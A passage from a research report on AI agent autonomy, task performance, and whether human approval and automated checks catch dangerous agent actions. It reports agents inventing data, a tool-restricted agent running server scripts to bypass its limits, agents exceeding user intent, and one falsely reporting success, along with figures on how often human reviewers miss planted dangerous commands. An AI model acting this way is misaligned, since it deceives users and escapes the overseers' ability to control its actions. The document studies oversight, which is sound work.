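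This seems to conflict with the predictability view, under which people should watch harder work more closely. Anthropic offers two explanations. First, a person can approve each step of a short task, but not practically when there are hundreds of steps. Second, complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway. Anthropic could not check the second explanation because the data does not show how long each user has been working with agents. Both percentages are upper limits, since the AI that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

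Complexity is also a poor measure of unpredictability, because a task can have many steps and still be familiar. Writing a compiler takes many steps, but the rules of the programming language define what the compiler must do, and engineers have standard tests for whether it works. Changing one line of code is simple, but the result is hard to predict if the change is a guess at the cause of a fault nobody has seen before. So the gap between 87% and 67% neither confirms nor refutes the predictability view. Searching for unknown security flaws is the more troubling example, because it is both complex and unpredictable.

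Some of Anthropic's other results look more like evidence that people grant agents more autonomy when the work is predictable. An AI rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for the agent's autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records scored only 3.2 for autonomy, with a risk of 4.4. Looking up a record is almost as routine as sending a reminder, so the difference in risk seems the better explanation. Cryptocurrency trading doesn't fit a rule based on predictability, since it scored 7.7 for autonomy in a notoriously unpredictable market. But Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real, and it chose these examples because they were extreme.

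### Who plans and who executes

The figures on approval don't measure how much choice an agent has over how it works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the person or the agent had made each one. These included planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

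On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in Claude Code sessions. Like the security team's investigating agent, Claude Code had wide freedom in how it pursued goals that people mostly set. This fits the engineers' advice to let agents choose their own steps in open-ended work, although Anthropic did not compare open-ended sessions with routine ones.

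People who knew more about the subject of their task got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's led to about 12. Part of this gap arises because experts give the agent different tasks. When Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, users and models, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions for an expert than for a novice, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

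Expertise here means knowledge of the particular task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when telling the agent which reconciliation rules to enforce. A long career doesn't guarantee such knowledge, which may be why years in the profession made no clear difference among Microsoft's developers. More actions per prompt also don't necessarily mean that an expert trusts the agent more. An expert can write a precise instruction that takes a long time to carry out but may leave the agent fewer choices than a novice's request to "fix the website".

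Anthropic included only interactive sessions, in which someone is present to answer. Agents that run automatically with nobody present account for a substantial share of use, and people probably decide much less of what those agents do.

### What organisations build

Companies that use agents usually give them less autonomy than individual programmers do. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that organisations were already using or piloting. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 systems.

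Of the 20 teams, 16 had built fixed workflows. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in a sandbox with automatic tests.

In the survey, 68% of the agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The respondents came largely from the researchers' networks and events, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

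These organisations are partly following the engineers' advice to fix the steps where work is predictable, since many teams adapted existing business processes. But when Pan and colleagues asked why they limited the number of steps, the teams mentioned the complexity of the problem, the time an agent takes, and the possibility that an agent will plan differently each time. The last reason concerns the predictability of the agent rather than of the work. Teams also struggled to check results. The insurance agent's developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or money has been lost. A team in that position might keep the agent constrained however predictable the work was.

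Newer figures suggest that the use of agents has spread faster than their autonomy. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. In April 2026, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% the year before. Yet 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. The survey also found that 68% preferred "predictable, single-agent setups", but this describes how people arrange their agents and doesn't measure how predictable the tasks were.

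*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, a case study from October 2026, reports that people stepped in an average of 2.9 times per request (median 2) in a system that handles software requests for banking products. One of the two products studied needed more rounds of work per request than the other (9.4 against 6.7) but slightly fewer interventions (2.6 against 3). More rounds may mean that the requests were more complex or ambiguous. As in Anthropic's data, longer work did not bring more human involvement, though two products are far too few to establish a pattern.

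### Ranking the predictors

The six factors that might explain how much autonomy people grant are hard to compare, because researchers measured them in different ways. The Microsoft survey allows a rough comparison of five. For the traits and ratings in the table, the odds ratio compares developers one standard deviation above the average with those one standard deviation below it. For task type, it compares the categories with the highest and lowest ratios, which makes that factor look somewhat stronger than the others.

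| Rank | Predictor | Odds of accepting more autonomy | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task type | About 5 times as high for quality and risk as for meta-work | Wheeler and colleagues found large differences between areas of life; Shao and colleagues found small ones between tasks |
| 2 | Experience with AI | 1.7 times as high | Experienced Claude Code users approve automatically about twice as often |
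| 3 | Risk tolerance | 1.9 times as high | None in these studies |
| 4 | Identity | 0.8 times as high | People who fear a less fulfilling life want less automation |
| 5 | Accountability | 0.9 times as high, and not clearly different from 1 | None in these studies |
| Unranked | Predictability | Not measured | Only indirect |

Experience ranks above risk tolerance, despite its slightly smaller ratio, because it also appears in records of what people do, while risk tolerance rests on one survey in which developers described themselves. Identity and accountability rank close together. Identity affected both the overall level and the decision to give up the sign-off, while accountability had a clear effect only at the action boundary, where the same comparison gives 0.7. Even the highest-ranked factor has a modest effect compared with the unexplained differences between individuals.

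Predictability is unranked because none of these studies measured it, and it may explain some of the effects of task type and experience. But task type also includes how much harm a mistake could do, how easily people can check the result, and whether they think a human ought to do the work. When they conflict with predictability, as in onboarding a colleague or fetching a medical record, people seem to follow the other considerations.

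A company with good logs could test more directly whether people grant agents more autonomy when the work is predictable. It could count how many of an agent's runs follow the same sequence of actions, as Microsoft's cloud-networking group does, and have staff separately rate how serious an error would be. It could then compare tasks with equally serious errors to see whether people automatically approve the agent's actions more often when the work is more repetitive.

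## How constrained and autonomous agents perform in different kinds of work

The autonomy people grant an agent depends partly on what they feel comfortable with, so it is weak evidence of what works. Researchers have also measured how well agents perform. If predictable work suits agents, they should do best in repetitive jobs with clear rules. If the engineers are right about fixed steps, constraints should help most in those jobs too. The experiments only partly support each prediction.

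How well a constrained agent performs depends a lot on what the researchers constrained. They can give an agent detailed instructions, limit its tools, or fix the order of its steps, all of which leave it less choice about how to do the work. An agent that benefits from detailed instructions may still do badly with few tools. None of the experiments compared agents that needed approval with agents that did not, so the results are more directly relevant to the engineers' argument than to the case for dropping sign-offs.

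### Detailed instructions

In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, Milsom (2025) gave an agent the same 12 office tasks twice, once with a brief prompt and once with a detailed one. The agent ran on GPT-4o in a simulated firm with a document store, a customer database and a chat system.

In one task, the agent had to compare the trust shares recorded in the customer database with those in the trust deed. The brief prompt named the files and asked for a list of discrepancies. The detailed prompt set out five steps, gave the location of local copies of the files, specified an extra column, and told the agent to upload the result.

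| | Brief prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checks passed | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
| Average steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost | $0.137 | $0.124 |

All ten extra checks came from four tasks. The agent's score rose from 25% to 75% on both the trust comparison and a pension forecast, from 50% to 100% on a client's net worth, and from 20% to 100% on a client's total assets. The other eight scores did not change, although two were already perfect. If the prompts made no difference, four changes would all go in the same direction about one time in eight, so this is only modest evidence.

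The agent had copies of the files in its workspace with both kinds of prompt, but only the detailed prompts included instructions to use them. With brief prompts, the agent often failed to open the online versions and sometimes invented data instead. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing where to find the files rather than from being restricted, and a team could tell an agent where to look without prescribing its steps.

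Three of the tasks that did not improve required the agent to coordinate through chat, calendars or an issue tracker. The agent scored between 33% and 40% on them with either prompt, mainly because it could not get messages and updates through. A more detailed prompt did make some work cheaper. With it, the agent sorted expenses in 9 steps instead of 20, at about a third of the cost and with the same score.

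GPT-4o was released in 2024, and a current model would probably handle log-ins and uploads much better. It might also find the files without help, which would make detailed prompts less useful. But no model can work out which columns a firm wants if nobody has written them down.

### A catalogue of tools

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared agents on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for managing code, and ERPNext for orders, stock and accounts. The researchers, most of whom work at ServiceNow, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

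One type of agent could use only a catalogue of ready-made tools, such as one for creating an incident report. Web agents clicked through the same pages a human user would. Terminal agents wrote their own commands for each system's API, the interface through which programs read and change its records. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models.

| System | Tools in the catalogue | Catalogue agents | Web agents | Terminal agents |
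|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5–18.5% | 62.1–77.6% | 73.6–79.1% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2–48.9% | 81.4–84.6% | 71.3–80.2% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6–68.9% | 61.8–81.6% | 67.6–76.8% |

The agents with the fewest choices did worst, even though they worked in highly structured systems, where every record has set fields and every request has a set form. One task was to order an iPad. The catalogue agent found the product but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent made several mistakes in its commands, but it tried other ways of sending the request and placed the order.

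On ServiceNow, 210 of the 330 tasks needed an operation that the catalogue did not include. Even on the other 120 tasks, catalogue agents succeeded only 24–39% of the time, compared with 76–87% for terminal agents. A ready-made tool for creating an incident might fill in only a handful of the dozens of fields the system accepts, and the agent had no way to set the others.

Bechard and colleagues then gave two of the models a single general tool that could send any request to the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate across all three systems rose from 32.9% with the catalogues to 73.5% with the general tool, about the same as for the terminal agent, and the average cost fell from $0.51 to $0.15. The seven ERPNext tools were also general, since they could create, read and update any type of record, which helps explain why they worked fairly well.

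Even when a system has a formal structure, a list of tools made by someone else may not fit the work. The researchers used popular open-source catalogues without adapting them, whereas a company that built tools for its own invoice checks would presumably include every operation those checks require. The experiment is therefore evidence against restricting an agent to tools that nobody has matched to the job, but not strong evidence against the engineers' fixed workflows.

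A capable newer model would probably make better use of a poor catalogue, but sometimes in ways the company would not like. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, a catalogue agent created a script and ran it on the server to reach data that none of its tools exposed. The restriction led the agent to use a method that is harder to audit. Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting the account the agent logs in with, for example to read-only access, because the limit applies to every command the agent writes. They did not test this approach against attacks or misuse, and their success rates measure only whether the agent made the requested change, not whether it changed anything else.

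The researchers also tested whether terminal agents improve with practice. When an agent could keep notes between tasks, its success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points on ServiceNow, 5.3 on ERPNext and 1.6 on GitLab. On ServiceNow, its average cost fell by 43.7%. Most of the notes recorded pitfalls and field names. The notes grew quickly during the first third of the ServiceNow and ERPNext tasks, then levelled off once the agent had encountered most types of task. This is fairly direct evidence that past cases help an agent with similar new ones, although the researchers ran the tasks only once, in one order and with one model.

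### A fixed order of steps

In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois released Agentless, which fixed software bugs in three set stages: finding the faulty code, writing a repair, and testing it. A model did the work within each stage but could not change the order. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Agentless as showing that this procedure fixed bugs more effectively than letting an agent plan.

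That result is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, the developers of SWE-agent, a coding agent that plans its own steps, released a much simpler version that gave a model little more than a command line and solved most of the bugs in a human-checked set. Widely used coding agents such as Claude Code also choose their own steps. These later successes show that coding agents no longer need a fixed procedure to do well, but the models also improved greatly over the same period, so they don't show that free planning is better with the same model. Organisations have been slower to give up fixed procedures, and most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed still used fixed workflows.

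*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares planning arrangements while holding the model constant. Across four models and 23 retail tasks, an arrangement labelled "Fixed" raised success by 7.17 percentage points over a placebo. One model, Qwen, did 3.39 points better when it planned for itself than with Fixed, but the interval around that estimate runs from about 8 points worse to 15 points better. Planning help seems useful, but the experiment doesn't show whether an agent should make its own plan.

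Some developers now combine constraint and autonomy. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a model starts with a general workflow whose stages are fixed, but it decides what each stage involves. It explores the problem and writes a plan for that case before it acts. For a software bug, the plan names the relevant files, the suspected cause, and the proposed repair and tests.

A fixed order of steps is easiest to justify when it comes from the work. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes a system that assigns customs codes to goods. The codes narrow from chapter to heading to subheading, and the system's stages follow that structure. An agent would gain little from choosing a different order. In bug fixing, by contrast, a failed test may show that the agent was looking at the wrong file, so it has to return to an earlier step.

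### Fixed-procedure and open-ended work

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues compared agents with people across five kinds of work. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to ChatGPT's agent, to Manus, and to two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. An AI model divided each recording of the work into steps and matched the agents' steps with the humans'. The researchers then corrected the matches.

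| Kind of work | Steps that matched | Human success | Agent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation and administration | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Agents and people followed similar steps in work with a fairly fixed procedure, but different steps in more open-ended work. In design, the match between their steps was not clearly better than chance. The people browsed templates and adjusted the layout by eye, while the agents mostly wrote code.

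Agents' steps matched humans' most closely in engineering, but agents succeeded least there and did best in writing and design. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect if predictable work suited agents. Knowing the usual procedure was evidently not enough for them to succeed. In engineering, they struggled to set up software and start servers, and in administration they had trouble reading scanned bills. One agent that could not read the bills made up plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet.

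This evidence against the predictability view is suggestive rather than strong. Writing and design had only two tasks each, and the writing tasks, a financial report and a job description, were fairly structured. The automatic checks also probably missed some of what makes a design good. For example, all the agents' web pages worked only on laptops, while two of the three humans made pages that adapted to phones and tablets.

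Overall, the humans succeeded 84.6% of the time and the agents 47.3%. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. A freelancer charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures exclude the time someone would need to find and correct an agent's mistakes.

About a quarter of the human recordings involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who did not use it, but people who used it to automate whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, and less experienced workers may have been more likely to automate whole tasks.

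In another test, a person found the files for a data-analysis task that Manus had failed, and Manus then did the analysis correctly. Together they finished 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This is a single demonstration, but it supports setting an agent's independence separately for each step of a task. The analysis suited the agent but the search for files did not, although both were part of the same routine task.

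### Tasks with more steps

A later study led by the same researcher, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked at how success changes as tasks become more complex. The researchers gathered recorded runs from many agent benchmarks and counted the smallest meaningful steps in each task. They then defined an agent's autonomy as

Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

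Here k is the number of steps in a task, SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that length, and H is the success rate the user requires. If a user requires 80%, and an agent completes 90% of two-step tasks, 82% of four-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks, its autonomy is 4. This number measures what the agent can do, not how much autonomy people grant it.

In software engineering, where the agents did best overall, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew, as one would expect if errors compound. The researchers omitted uncertainty and the dependence between steps from their measure because benchmark descriptions rarely reveal them, so the curves show how success varies with the length of the work, not its predictability.

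One suggestion is that users divide a task into simpler parts when it is too complex for an agent to meet their requirement. This worked badly in an experiment on work that looks even easier to divide than a programming job with separable pieces. The advice does seem sensible for that kind of programming job.

### Long repetitive tasks

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks in which an agent repeats a similar procedure for each item in a batch, such as entering receipts into an expense report, marking a class's exam papers or filing research notes. Each task takes a person roughly 50 to 200 steps. The receipts vary in layout and quality, but the procedure is the same for each, so this is close to the work that people would hand to an agent under the predictability view.

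People completed 82.62% of the tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.4 using the computer through its screen, completed 11.53%, although it got 51.39% of the individual items right. An agent running on the older GPT-5 completed 2.78%. The two agents also used different software, but the gap suggests that these scores quickly become outdated, and current models would probably do better.

Repetition raises the accuracy an agent needs on each item. To enter 20 receipts without an error 90% of the time, an agent must enter each one correctly about 99.5% of the time (0.9^(1/20)). Agents also sometimes failed because they stopped before finishing. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 processed two of five files, treated the job as finished, and moved on to the covering email, which it did not send.

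Wu and colleagues tried to solve this by imposing a structure. One agent prepared the task and divided it into items, a fresh agent handled each item in turn, and a final agent finished the job. All of them ran on GPT-5. They got 16.01% of the items right, compared with 25.31% when a single agent did everything.

The agents ran into trouble because they worked on the same form without sharing a memory. In one expense report, the first four receipts went well. The fifth agent wrongly decided that the uploaded receipts were incorrect, removed them, looked for the originals in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth started with the damaged form, misunderstood what remained to be done, uploaded its own receipt and reported success. The structure fixed the order of the items but did not stop an agent from undoing earlier agents' work. A rule against deleting other receipts might have helped more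 than the division of labour did.

A human demonstration worked better. A person showed the procedure for a few items, and the agent could look up the relevant part at each step. This raised the share of correct items from 25.31% to 41.24%, but only from 16.01% to 27.40% with the divided arrangement. The agent was free to depart from the demonstration, so it helped as guidance rather than as a binding order. Wang, Shao and colleagues found something similar when they showed an agent how a person had read scanned bills one by one. The agent then completed the task correctly. However, a demonstration did not help an agent that already knew the procedure but could not open the files.

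GPT-5.4 got 66.54% of items right in web forms, 29.00% in spreadsheets and 23.96% in documents. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how easily mistakes can be undone. Actions in a web form are limited and mostly reversible, whereas one stray drag or paste can ruin a spreadsheet. An agent may therefore be much better suited to one job than to another that is equally repetitive.

A supporter of the predictability view can reply that a company would at least notice an 11.53% completion rate on the first day, but this still means accepting that predictable work can be hard for an agent. They can also reply that an engineer would probably use a fixed workflow and call a model only to read each receipt, but the agent would then have very little independence.

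### Rules the agent cannot see

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a version of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, many of which act without telling the user. Suppose an agent assigns several pieces of equipment to an employee. One rule lowers the security clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, and another then takes away any item that requires a higher clearance. Each assignment is correct when the agent makes it, and the system reports it as a success, but the employee may end up without the equipment.

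The researchers tested four models on 50 tasks that took 13 steps on average. They counted how often each model reached the goal, and how often it did so without breaking any of the constraints in its instructions. They ran the tasks again with logs that listed every database change after each action.

| Model | Reached the goal | Without breaking a constraint | Reached the goal, with logs | Without breaking a constraint, with logs |
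|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With 50 tasks, 2% is a single success, so the differences between models in the second column mean little. The logs clearly helped, but they also raised the cost per task, from $1.79 to $3.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may follow the logs better. Without logs, even a much better model would have to guess at rules it had never seen or check the records after each change.

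Formal structure explains this result less well than predictability does. The system follows its rules exactly, so someone who knew them could foresee what would happen, but the work is open, in Xu and colleagues' sense, for an agent that starts without knowing them. Gupta and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger such chains of events, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary office work.

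They did not test how an agent performs with a written description of the hidden rules. That comparison would be useful because a company could supply a description fairly cheaply. If it worked as well as the logs, the company could improve the agent's results without taking away any of its choices.

### Results by kind of work

The percentages in the table come from different tests and models, so they are comparable only within a row.

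| Kind of work | Constraint or change | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial office tasks (Milsom) | Detailed instructions | Checks passed rose from 49.0% to 69.4%, but tasks that relied on chat or calendars did not improve | GPT-4o |
| IT support in ServiceNow (Bechard and colleagues) | Catalogue of narrow tools | 11.5–18.5% success, against 73.6–79.1% with a terminal | Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
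| Code management in GitLab (Bechard and colleagues) | Catalogue of narrow tools | 45.2–48.9% success, against 71.3–80.2% with a terminal | Same |
| Fixing software bugs (Agentless) | Fixed order of three stages | More effective than free planning in 2024; leading coding agents now plan their own steps | Models from 2024 |
| Retail tasks (*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*) | "Fixed" planning arrangement | 7.17 points better than a placebo; for Qwen, not clearly different from planning for itself | Four models, including Qwen |
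| Fixed-procedure work: engineering, administration, data analysis (Wang, Shao and colleagues) | None | 25.0–52.1% success | ChatGPT agent, Manus, OpenHands |
| More open-ended work: writing and design (Wang, Shao and colleagues) | None | 60.6–64.6% success | Same |
| Long repetitive tasks (Wu and colleagues) | Separate agent for each item | Correct items fell from 25.31% to 16.01% | GPT-5 |
| Long repetitive tasks (Wu and colleagues) | Human demonstration, not binding | Correct items rose from 25.31% to 41.24% | GPT-5 |
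| Business system with hidden rules (Gupta and colleagues) | Logs of every change | Success without breaking a constraint rose from 2–8% to 14–30% | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 |

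## Whether human approval keeps an agent in check

None of those experiments tested approval, yet all three views of autonomy rely on the assumption that an agent does less harm when a person must approve its actions first. That is true only if the person notices when they should refuse.

### How often people refuse

By default, Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole jobs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a slightly lower approval rate for single actions, 93%, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

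A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of an agent's actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. The rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully either, because a plan contains many steps. Suppose that a user objects to any one step with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. The chance of objecting to at least one step in a plan of 16 is

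1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

A user who reviewed plans as attentively as single actions would therefore reject 39% of such plans. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design.

Users' settings are better evidence that many find the approval prompts a nuisance. About 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

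### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure how often people catch dangerous actions, researchers need to know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

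The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the commands through "auto mode", in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
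| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have refused about 16 if the two safeguards had failed independently. Some commands were apparently hard for both to catch, which makes a person a weaker backup than one would expect from the figure of 13.6%.

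Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's results did not change with session length. Fatigue probably explains part of the decline. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, so the later group could have contained more careless people. Repetition can't explain why testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts.

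The testers were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do real harm. Programmers whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that working programmers catch, though it is good evidence that a permission prompt can fail badly even when the danger is visible.

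The study also counted only wrong approvals, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has measured both wrong approvals and wrong refusals for the automated check. An early version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

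### From the test to real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A rating of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

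Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better habits. Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer than it is. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which lead to serious harm, and the safety systems flag 160 manual sessions and 400 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be about 6.3% for manual approval and 2.5% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Rates of harm across all sessions would be more informative.

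Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Large organisations could choose for themselves at first. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

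Anthropic built the check, paid for the study and benefits when its agent can run for longer without interruption, so its comparison needs independent replication. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. It also calls switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who already reads every request carefully.

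### Why repetition dulls attention

A user who reviews permission prompts is watching for something that rarely happens. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the user spends ten seconds on each request, the user will read for nearly three hours for every dangerous one. At the testers' average detection rate, the user would catch a dangerous request about every 20 hours, and at the 5% rate from late in the sessions, about every 56 hours. Because quick approval almost always turns out well, the user learns to approve quickly.

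Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe a related problem as a loss of situation awareness. A person has situation awareness when they know what is happening, understand what it means and can foresee what is likely to come next. According to the National Academies, people who oversee automation lose it because they are poor at sustained monitoring, may trust the system too much, may get little feedback from it, and are less engaged than when they do the work themselves. They are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous.

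Human oversight can weaken as a system becomes more reliable. The National Academies cite Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum," which says that as automation becomes more reliable and does more, the people overseeing it are less likely to know enough to take over. Automation also frees people for other tasks, which then compete for their attention. An analyst who lets an agent handle suspicious emails will spend the time on something else, since that was the reason for using the agent.

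Approval may therefore be least effective in routine work, where requests are many and errors are rare. This is an inference, because Anthropic recorded how many prompts testers had already seen, not how routine their work was. If it is right, approval may have been stopping few errors in predictable work, which is a reason to drop it there separate from the track-record argument. But it would also make the track record less reliable, since a reviewer who approves nearly everything will miss many of the agent's failures.

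The inference also poses a difficulty for the consequences view. Waghmare and Sufi's policy would have interrupted most of the harmless runs, and someone who has answered hundreds of unnecessary requests is poorly prepared to judge the next one.

### Does more automation make people worse at taking over?

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine did. With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as the machine worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and they had less situation awareness. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this pattern to tall trees falling harder than short ones.

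The evidence was stronger for the benefit than for the harm. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown, and only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. An agent that asks for approval is already past that point, because it has chosen the action. The person can still accept or refuse it, but does much less of the thinking that would help them decide well.

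Most participants in those experiments were students, and critics doubted that the results applied to experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews tested a plant's pressure relief valves with a computerised system that did more of the procedure in some conditions than in others. One valve failed to close. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during the failure did not appear.

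Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The valve failed but the computerised system kept working, so the crews never had to cope with a missing or mistaken assistant. To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators which readings were important, rather than what the readings were at the time, and operators might know which ones matter from general experience. The researchers also did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews the study could have missed a real effect. The operators reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

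Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on performance or response times. They also argued that the operators' complaints might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for complex work, which seems fair.

The most important objection to applying the nuclear crews' results to approval is that the crews faced a fault in the equipment, while a person who approves an agent's actions has to notice when the agent itself is wrong. Still, the results suggest that trained professionals can stay aware while a machine does more of a procedure. Experiments on students, or on paid testers with nothing at stake, may therefore exaggerate how inattentive experts become.

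### Showing people the AI's steps

Showing people how an AI reached its conclusion could help them understand the actions they approve, but the National Academies warn that greater transparency helps only once a person is paying attention to the system. Transparency can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as He, Hemmer and colleagues found when they asked 233 people to check facts with an AI's help (*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, 2025).

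Each person judged ten claims, using extracts from Wikipedia. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims. It had split each claim into three smaller ones and checked them separately, and He and colleagues varied how people used these steps. The last column of the table shows how often people kept a correct first answer when the AI's verdict was wrong.

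| Group | Correct final answers | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the AI's verdict | 71% | 80% | 73% |
| Also saw its steps and its answer to each | 67% | 83% | 47% |
| Worked through the same steps first, then saw the AI's answers | 66% | 75% | 65% |
| Did the same, and also rated how useful each extract was | 62% | 72% | 46% |

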